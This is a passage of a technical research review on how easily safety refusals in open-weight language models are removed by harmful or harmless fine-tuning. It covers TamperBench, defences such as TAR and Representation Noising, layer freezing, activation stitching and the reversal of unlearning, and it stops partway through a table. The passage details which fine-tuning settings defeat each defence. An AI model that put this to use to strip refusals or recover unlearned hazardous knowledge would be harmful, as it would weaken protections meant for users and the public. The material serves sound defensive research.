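TamperBench's results are in line with the lower figure. Among the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other groups had released, TAR did best. It lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, and after malicious tampering it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the TAR score only to 24%. The other four defended models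 refused about as rarely as the undefended one. One of them, CRL, held up better against fine-tuning on harmless data, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama Instruct and Qwen, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended figure. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. SDD's failure is especially informative because TamperBench rejects any attack that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. If SDD had worked as intended, acceptable attack settings should have been hard to find.

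The T-Vaccine and CTRL methods reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. CTRL's algorithm may not have caused the loss of ability, since plain SFT on the same data mixture reduced it just as much.

The defences look better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences for this weaker attack. Booster's score after the attack then fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR brought Llama 3 8B Instruct down from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences scored at least 0.82. They may therefore help when someone fine-tunes a model in good faith on data that happens to contain a few harmful examples.

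TamperBench didn't include Representation Noising, so there is no comparable figure for a defence that deliberately alters every layer. It also covered only defences that work through refusal. Defences that remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or never teach it, could be easier or harder to undo with fine-tuning.

Another group of methods protects safety during later fine-tuning. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates based on the model's activations when it refuses, then freeze the 10% of coordinates that matter most for safety. On a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning for a new task gave an unsafety score of 53.8, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the score to 34.0, and freezing 10% in the new coordinates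 lowered it to 14.7. This helps a company that controls the fine-tuning or a developer who wants to keep the model safe, but someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals can leave the protection out.

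## Does the depth of a change predict how easily it is removed?

In the tests so far, depth poorly predicts how easily further training removes a behaviour. When researchers froze the layers from which they could restore refusal, training on a hundred harmful examples still removed it by changing other layers. The depth at which a tuned model reverts to its base model's behaviour also has little relation to where its weights changed. The best evidence that depth matters is a 2024 defence that worked only if it could change the early layers.

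### What the hypothesis predicts

The idea that a change's depth predicts how easily it is removed follows from the wrapper account of fine-tuning. If post-training adds a thin correction and leaves the underlying capabilities intact, later training only has to undo the correction. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why harmful fine-tuning is so efficient.

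To test it, one can describe an update by each layer's share of its squared size,

$$e_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F^2}{\sum_k \|\Delta W_k\|_F^2}$$

and describe removal by the smallest number of harmful examples, $n^*$, that brings refusal below some threshold, such as 20% of harmful requests. The hypothesis then makes two separate predictions. If a few layers hold most of the update, $n^*$ should be small. It should also be small if most of the update lies near the output, because the earlier layers still process harmful text as they did before and further training has little to rebuild.

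To test this cleanly, researchers would train the same refusals into several copies of one base model, changing different layers in each, and compare $n^*$ once all the copies refused equally often. Apparently no one has run that experiment on ordinary refusal training, so the evidence comes from studies that each test part of the idea.

### A defence that needs the early layers

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case that depth matters. They applied their defence, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text, to Llama 2 7B Chat and then fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

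Representation Noising withstood harmful fine-tuning better than a simpler defence that only made harmful text less likely. The model with the simpler defence differed most from a harmfully fine-tuned model in the weights of its last layers, and its harmfulness score rose to 0.70 after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. With Representation Noising, the differences were spread more evenly across the layers, and the score stayed at 0.12.

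Rosati and colleagues retrained the defence with some layers frozen to test whether the spread mattered. The table gives the harmfulness score after later fine-tuning.

| Layers frozen while training the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
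| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the first 11 layers removed all the protection, while freezing the last 12 made almost no difference. The two groups are nearly the same size, so the result depends on which layers the defence could change, not just how many.

The row for freezing only the last layer doesn't fit the others. The score reached 0.67 after 10,000 examples, although freezing the last 12 layers, including that one, kept it at 0.13. Rosati and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its settings, which may explain the result, but that sensitivity also makes the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

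The result may also be specific to this defence. If the early layers can't change, they keep passing on a clear representation of harmful text, and the later layers have to destroy it by themselves. Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to destroy that representation. Even when every layer could change, higher learning rates with more data defeated the protection, as did harmful questions from a different dataset.

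### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests more directly, starting with ordinary chat models, whether protecting a particular depth protects refusal. It covers six models from four families, each fine-tuned on 5 to 100 harmful examples with three random seeds.

After fine-tuning, the models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe trained on each original model still separated the two in the fine-tuned version, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995. However, this ability mostly comes from pretraining. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions, with AUCs of 0.91–0.94 for the base models and 0.95–0.98 for the chat versions.

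To find where refusal could be restored, the researchers ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's residual stream with the original's, and they repeated this for every token the model generated. If $R(\ell)$ is the share of harmful requests refused when they did this at layer $\ell$, the recovery depth is

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\max}\}$$

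where $R_{\max}$ is the refusal rate after a replacement at the last layer. Refusal returned abruptly, not gradually. After 100 examples, the average recovery depth ranged from 47% of the way through the network in Tulu 3 8B to 81% in Yi 1.5 9B. It was the same after 50 examples as after 100. Activations taken from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% of refusals on Llama 3.1 8B, so the method doesn't work just by disrupting the harmful answer.

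The recovery depth seems like a natural place to defend against harmful fine-tuning. Earlier work on safety layers proposed a similar defence, freezing a band of middle layers during fine-tuning. In this experiment, the researchers froze every layer up to about the recovery depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table gives ranges over three seeds after 100 examples. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged which answers were unsafe.

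| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, with freezing | Unsafe, no freezing | Unsafe, with freezing | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
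| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the models, but it made their answers less harmful, which the control mostly did not. About 30% of the answers from the frozen models contained no standard refusal but were still safe, up from 7% without freezing. Many of these restated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical. The layers up to the recovery depth therefore have some influence on safety, but freezing them does not fully protect it.

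The main runs used LoRA on the attention matrices, but full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B with the same layers frozen also left refusal at 0–1%. Freezing the exact bands published in the safety-layers work, on four of the models it had studied, left refusal between 0% and 19%, no better than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. The defence may still help against ordinary instruction data and backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a chosen behaviour), which the original work had tested. That work had not shown that the layers resist directly harmful data.

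*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also reports that people who know how a defence works can adapt their fine-tuning to get around it.

### The damage moves to other layers

On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers froze progressively more of the network and measured the recovery depth again each time.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
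| 0–11 | 15, 18, 18 |
| 0–17 | 27, 27, 28 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this movement is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Replacing activations there changes nothing, so the recovery depth has to lie above them. The size of the jump is more informative, because with layers 0–17 frozen, refusal could have returned at layer 18 or 19 but stayed near zero until layer 27.

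The reverse test led to the same conclusion. Inserting the damaged model's activations into the original Llama at layer 28 cut the refusal rate from 93–95% to zero, while inserting activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left it at 78–85%.

The recovery depth moved less in the other five models. It ended up two layers above the frozen part in Tulu and OLMo 2 7B, and four to nine layers above it in Qwen. Only Llama showed the large jump, but in every model fine-tuning still removed refusal in a different way.

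When no layers were frozen, restoring Llama's original activations at layer 15 brought refusal back, so the changes to the upper layers weren't enough to suppress it on their own. When training could change only the upper layers, its changes there were enough. Across the five frozen settings, the total update shrank to as little as 55% of its usual size, but the average change to each trainable matrix grew to as much as 157%. The recovery depth therefore describes the solution training happened to find, and other solutions exist. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, training any one of several layers could produce most of the gain.

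Chen and colleagues' research on how a model's internal mechanisms move during fine-tuning helps explain this. They found that the important connections shifted even when the model had already mastered the task, so a map made before training becomes inaccurate. Restricting training to 800 components made the connections shift further. In training to remove biological knowledge, their score for how far the attention connections moved rose from 0.84 with unrestricted training to 1.05 with the located components and 1.12 with random ones. Those experiments didn't involve refusal, but they are consistent with the finding that restricted training uses different parts of the network.

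The depth of the weight update didn't track the recovery depth either. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100 moved the bulk of the update towards later layers in all four models examined, but the average recovery depth stayed the same. The last layer to write the original model's refusal direction was deeper than the recovery depth in two models and shallower in the other two.

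### When freezing does help

Freezing the lower layers works much better when there are few harmful examples. With five examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91–96% of harmful requests when its lower layers were frozen, 0–5% without freezing, and 16–24% in the control. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo 2 7B kept 95–98% of its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some. In Yi, the control worked nearly as well, so the position of the frozen layers may not have mattered.

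Freezing could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama refused 74–92% of the time and still learned its intended task. With 15 harmful examples, refusal fell to 8–14%. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them without the freezing, as with other protections applied during fine-tuning.

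The other exception is OLMo 2, where changing only the last layers was often not enough to remove refusal. The table shows how much refusal remained after training only those layers on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Last two layers trainable | Last layer trainable |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33–50% | 66–73% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71–78% | 90–96% |
| The other four | 0–13% | 0–11% |

It isn't clear why OLMo 2 differs. Having fewer weights to train doesn't explain it, because refusal survived less well when the researchers left the same number of layers trainable at the start of the network.

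Depth also affected the kind of damage fine-tuning did. Training only the first four layers cut the refusal rate to 32% or less in all six models, and 50–95% of answers were unsafe. Training only the last four removed most refusals in five models, but in Tulu, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen at most 28% of answers were unsafe. Changes to the last layers seem able to suppress the wording of a refusal without making the model give useful harmful answers, so counting only refusals would make these changes look more damaging than they are.

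The same experiments allow a rough check of whether models with a greater recovery depth lose refusal sooner. Yi had the greatest depth, at 81%, and lost its refusals after five examples. Tulu and OLMo 2 7B had the smallest, at 47% and 50%, and needed 25 examples. This pattern is consistent with late changes being easier to undo. But Llama, at 53%, also needed only five examples, and the experiments covered just six models and five doses. The recovery depth also comes from the damaged model, so it may not show where the original safety training acted.

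### Returning a tuned model to its base behaviour

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, looked directly at the effects of post-training. They ran a base model and its tuned version on the same text and replaced the tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, at every token. They call this stitching. With a stitch at layer $\ell$ of $L$, the text passes through

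$$\underbrace{\text{base layers } 1,\dots,\ell}_{\text{before the stitch}} \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{\text{tuned layers } \ell+1,\dots,L}_{\text{after the stitch}}$$

Stitching late enough will almost certainly restore the base model's behaviour, because few tuned layers remain. How early this happens is more informative. The table shows the stitch point at which the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell halfway to the base model's level.

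| Tuned model | Depth of the halfway point |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 31% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 88% |

In Llama 2 and Mistral, about two-thirds of the tuned layers were still running but couldn't restore refusal. Some of the deeper figures are uncertain. A later analysis in the same paper puts the halfway point at layer 22 of 32 (69%) for Tülu and layer 17 of 28 (61%) for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 2 also produced a lot of meaningless text when stitched beyond about 30% depth, so its refusal rates there are based on fewer answers.

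The reversal depends on the content of the activations. At layer 10 of Llama 2, stitching cut refusal to 28%, while random noise of the same size left it at 98%. Adding the average difference between the two models left refusal at 94%, so a single fixed direction wasn't enough. Refusal in Llama 2 also seems to depend on many layers at once. Swapping in any four consecutive base layers left refusal at 94% or more, but swapping in base layers 3 to 10 cut it to 33%.

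Sharma and Trivedi then tested whether simpler measurements predict the reversal depth across 29 combinations of model and behaviour. The behaviours included refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

| Possible predictor | Rank correlation with reversal depth |
|---|---|
| Layer after the largest weight change | 0.35 |
| Depth that splits the weight change in half | 0.32 |
| Depth where the difference in activations starts to grow quickly | −0.02 |
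| Depth where that difference is most consistent across prompts | −0.01 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant, but the two for weights were close (p = 0.06 and 0.09), so a weak relationship is possible. The test also has less power than it would with 29 independent cases, because the cases come from only six pairs of models, and each pair has a single profile of weight changes no matter how many behaviours it is tested on.

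Those profiles barely differ in the three pairs for which the paper gives figures. In Llama 2, Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu, 47–54% of the weight change lay in the second half of the network. Yet refusal reversed at very different depths in these models. The depth also varied between behaviours within a model. In Tülu, sycophancy returned to the base model's level by 19–25% of the way through the network, far earlier than refusal did, so a single profile of weight changes can't explain both depths.

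### The same refusal data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a training method. Sharma and Trivedi therefore trained two base models on the same mixtures of refusals and harmless answers. They ran each method five times, varying the amount of data, the number of passes over it or the random seed. Every trained model refused at least 99% of harmful prompts.

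| Base model | Training | Layer where refusal fell halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | All weights | 30–31 in three runs, never in two |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, rank 8 | 12–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, rank 64 | 16–20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | All weights | Never |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA, rank 8 | 26 in three runs, never in two |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA, rank 64 | 26 in two runs, never in three |

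On Llama, refusal withstood stitching 10 to 19 layers deeper when it was installed by full fine-tuning than when it was installed by LoRA. Even at layers 30 and 31, the fully fine-tuned models mostly produced meaningless text instead of harmful answers. The amount of data and the adapter's rank had much smaller and less consistent effects.

This is good evidence that the parameterisation affects how deep a refusal can withstand stitching. If the same property made refusal harder to fine-tune away, the fully trained models should also need more harmful examples to lose it. The models would be ideal for testing this, since they start with the same refusal rate and were trained on the same data, but Sharma and Trivedi didn't fine-tune them further.

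### Why reversal by stitching isn't removal

Stitching doesn't change the tuned weights and has to supply the base model's activations continuously. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced the activations for the prompt only, Llama 2 kept refusing at every depth. When they continued the replacement through the answer, refusal fell to 3% from layer 15 onward. Fine-tuning has to find new weights that work without the base model's activations. How easily it finds them depends on the data, the objective and the learning rate, whose effects stitching doesn't measure.

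A model can also be trained to withstand changes to its activations. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recover when the base model's activations replaced its own for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. Its refusal rate under this replacement rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, and its average across 26 kinds of jailbreak rose from 51.0% to 74.6%. They didn't test whether the new refusals survive harmful fine-tuning.

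Sharma and Trivedi note that reversal at a given layer doesn't show where training installed the behaviour either. The important changes may lie before the stitch, or the later layers may also contain important changes that can't overcome the base model's activations. To tell these apart, they swapped the order, running the tuned layers first and then the base layers.

In Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu, the tuned layers up to the reversal depth were enough to make the base model refuse, so refusal seems to be localised in those models. In Llama 2, stitching removed refusal at layer 10, but the reverse stitch didn't reach 90% of the tuned model's refusal rate until layer 14. Early stitching also removed sycophancy in Llama 2 and Tülu, but no number of tuned layers fully installed it in the base model.

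The recovery depth and the reversal depth also differ within the same model. For OLMo 2 13B Instruct, the recovery depth after harmful fine-tuning was 52%, but the base model's activations reversed refusal at 35%. Recovery depth measures where harmful fine-tuning can be repaired, and reversal depth measures where post-training can be undone, so there is no reason to expect a single "depth of refusal" to predict both.

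### Unlearning, where the edited layers are known

Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a model, and some change only a few chosen layers. These are a useful check on stitching because the location of the change is known in advance. Sharma and Trivedi tested three unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B, a 32-layer chat model, on 100 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score 25%.

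| Method | Layers changed | Score after unlearning | What stitching recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6–8 | 26% | Original score at layer 6 |
| ELM | 5–8 | 24% | About half by layer 6, nearly all by the last edited layers |
| SimNPO | All | 53% | Original score at layers 11–13 |

Stitching passes this check reasonably well. The score recovered within the edited layers for the narrow edits, and in later layers for SimNPO. So the depth profile of a weight change can be informative when the change is confined to three or four layers, but it is less useful for ordinary post-training, which changes every layer.

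The narrow edits were also easier to reverse by restoring layers from the original model. Restoring one of RMU's three edited layers raised the score to between 47% and 63% on the full set of 1,273 questions, where the original model scored 65%. For SimNPO, restoring the best single layer raised the score from 46% to 55%, and recovering nearly all of the original score required restoring a group of at least four layers. This supports the prediction that narrow changes are easier to undo, but only for someone who has the original weights.

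Recovering a score doesn't prove that the unlearned model still had the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by giving the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order. After stitching, RMU's answers matched the original model's order 61% of the time and its own order 13% of the time, so the original model was supplying the answers. Changing the activations without using the original model still raised RMU's score from 31% to 49% and ELM's from 24% to 39% on a held-out set, so some knowledge had survived.

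### Changing the right weights

Fine-tuning tests on edited facts and memorised data suggest that how easily a change is removed depends more on whether training changed the weights that hold the information than on how deep those weights are. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three language models to associate particular athletes with a different sport. They then retrained each edited model on the true answers for half the athletes and tested it on the other half. If the original facts were still in the weights, relearning some of them might bring back the rest.

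Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after Guo and colleagues edited the components picked out by causal tracing, but only about 20% after they edited the MLP layers where the models look up an athlete's sport. Both edits covered the same number of parameters. They argue that causal tracing tends to find components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact itself in place. This agrees with the finding that the layer where researchers can trace a fact isn't necessarily the best place to edit it.

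The lookup layers come before the components that produce the answer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of function. The retraining result also comes from only one of the editing tasks. On the others, the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever components had been edited.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, separated precision from depth by deciding in advance where a model would store information. They trained 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the personal details of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, scattered through all but the last two layers. The information to be removed and the information to be kept were therefore spread across the layers in the same way but stored in different weights.

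They then unlearned some of the details with several methods, including one that could change only the weights storing those details. Existing methods barely distinguished those weights from the rest. For email addresses in the 1B model, the best of them, SimNPO, had an AUC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The restricted method scored 0.915, as expected. More importantly, its model leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details.

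Precise targeting didn't always help. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO's changes held up under further training just as well, even though they were poorly targeted. The informed method also used a different objective from SimNPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of weights. Running the informed method's objective without restricting which weights it could change would show how much of the advantage came from knowing where the information was.

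## Do curvature, subspaces or output-side layers predict removal better than depth?

No study has yet shown that curvature, subspaces or output-side layers predict removal better than depth. One idea is that fine-tuning disrupts the last layers, where a model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. Another is that training gradually moves the weights in a few directions to which safety is unusually sensitive. Both ideas describe the damage fairly well but have not reliably predicted it. The idea that safety has its own weight subspace has the least support, because the directions that matter for safety also matter for mathematics. Most of these experiments used harmless data for fine-tuning, so their results apply more to accidental loss of refusals than to deliberate removal.

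### Sharpness near the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to route its existing representations of harm to a refusal. On this account, harmless fine-tuning breaks the routing near the output and leaves the representations intact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra SFT on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Before and after, they measured how sensitive refusals were to each weight matrix $W_b$, using the empirical Fisher information matrix:

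$$F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{W_b} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a refusal and $N$ is 100. The sharpness of the matrix is the largest eigenvalue of $F_b$:

$$A_b = \max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top F_b\, v$$

Sharpness, $A_b$, is the average squared slope of the refusal's log-probability along the steepest direction. Moving the weights a short distance $\alpha$ along that direction should change the model's answers by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 A_b\alpha^2$. If sharpness rises 11.2-fold, a step 3.3 times shorter produces the same divergence.

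Guo and colleagues found an 11.2-fold rise in sharpness in the last layer's MLP down projection. As a control, they trained a model on science questions, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples and measured its sharpness for correct answers, which rose only 1.2-fold in the same projection.

Sharpness may have risen because the model was refusing less, rather than causing the lost refusals. The formula uses fixed refusals, not answers sampled from the model, so the slopes grow whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse. Suppose the model chooses between one refusing and one complying token, and refuses with probability $p$. The squared slope with respect to the refusing token's score is $(1-p)^2$, so a fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises it a hundredfold. The same effect could explain why the extra safety training had lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers, especially since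 the test refusals came from the training set. It doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while refusals disappeared, so the location may still be informative.

Sharpness before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of removal. The safety-trained model was much flatter than the model it started from, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 59.6%.

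Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the gap between the two models in how strongly they prefer refusing words to complying ones. As with the patching scores of Nguyen and colleagues, replacing the last layer's activation gives a result close to 100% wherever the damage was, so the 96.9% is weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

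Reading out the intermediate layers as words better supports the routing account. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

### Harmless fine-tuning with LoRA and with all weights

Guo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the ordinary instruct models, without extra safety training. The table shows ASR on harmful requests and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, both averaged over two seeds.

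| Model | Weights trained | Measure | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | ASR | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | ASR | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | MMLU | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | ASR | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | ASR | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
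| Qwen2.5 7B | All | MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | MMLU | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

LoRA may look so protective here only because it changed the models less. Its learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues don't report how well each version learned from Alpaca, which a fair comparison would require. With harmful data and tuned settings, TamperBench found almost no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

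The MMLU scores also complicate the claim that safety is much more fragile than general ability. Llama lost nearly 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen fits the claim better, since it lost fewer than 5 points while its ASR rose by 56.

If sharpness caused the collapse, an optimiser that seeks flat regions should help. Guo and colleagues tried one, ASAM. After 100 examples, it held ASR to 32.7% on Qwen but only to 63.3% on Llama, far worse than LoRA on both. This is only a partial test, because ASAM flattens the loss on the new data, not the loss on refusals.

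Choosing safer training examples didn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how far their gradients pointed towards harmful behaviour and trained on the 100 lowest-ranked. ASR still reached 53–71%, depending on the model version and the ranking method, compared with 63–83% for random examples.

### SFT and DPO under the same later training

The same paper comes close to providing the missing comparison of safety-training methods. It reports on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each fine-tuned further on Alpaca with all weights trainable.

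| Extra safety training | ASR before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

DPO falls between the two SFT versions after 100 examples and is level with the larger one after 5,000. The amount or kind of safety data seems to matter at least as much as the choice between SFT and DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because all four versions started from a model that Meta had already trained with both methods, and the paper didn't use matched data for SFT and DPO. It also didn't test RLHF with PPO.

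On two other safety benchmarks, 100 Alpaca examples wiped out 77% and 95% of what the larger round of SFT had gained.

### A few examples bring refusals back

Refusals were as easy to restore as to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

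Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered ASR without changing the weights, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. Guo and colleagues infer that the model still had the representations needed for safety and had lost only the link between them and refusal.

That is plausible, and it fits the lasting trace that Huang and colleagues found after safety training. But ten examples could also teach a model to refuse almost any request. The paper reports how the restored models did on knowledge and reading tests, but not whether they still answer harmless requests. Scores on one reading test, BoolQ, fell by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen when the researchers restored the larger-SFT versions after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Giving the same ten examples to a base model with no safety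 training would show how much of the recovery depends on what the safety-trained model had kept.

### Curvature and the fourth power of training time

A sharp direction does harm only if training moves the weights along it. A random update to $n$ weights puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into any fixed set of $d$ directions, so in a model with billions of weights, unrelated training should barely move along a few sensitive directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why it moves along them anyway.

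Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and $H$ the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how $g$ changes as the weights move. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for safety, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and $P$ the projection onto the span of its top $d$ eigenvectors. The theory needs three conditions, in which $\varepsilon$ is small.

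| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | $\lambda_d \ge \lambda$ and $\sum_{j>d}\lambda_j \le \varepsilon$ | Safety depends strongly on only $d$ directions |
| Initial orthogonality | $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$ | Training starts out almost perpendicular to them |
| Curvature coupling | $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert \ge \gamma$ | The path bends towards them as training continues |

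With very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are given by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3)$$

In the sensitive directions, the first term nearly vanishes, and the second leaves a displacement that grows with $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of the displacement, so to leading order it is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

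For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and safety is sensitive only to $y$. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $x + cxy$. The starting gradient is $(1, 0)$, so training at first changes only $x$, which falls to about $-t$ after training time $t$. The slope in $y$ is $cx$, or about $-ct$, so $y$ starts to rise and reaches about $ct^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, it comes to about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by about 16, which could look like a sudden collapse.

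The paper calls this degradation "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only if the coupling exists, which the theorem assumes. The proof also has a gap, because it approximates the safety loss with an error of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term the proof is meant to establish. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. A more careful proof might close the gap in general by controlling the extra terms.

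Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory. They computed Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers and found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of weight matrix. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because 100 gradients can't produce more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using 100 safety examples and 100 science examples. The top direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science. Similar wording in the refusals could explain some of that difference, since Labunets showed that refusals with the same first word push the activations in nearly the same direction.

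The other test used an overlap score:

$$\mathrm{OS} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)$ is the weight update written as one long vector and $R$ is a random projection that makes the calculation manageable. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and compared this score with harmfulness, which another language model rated from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the harmfulness ratings.

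| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
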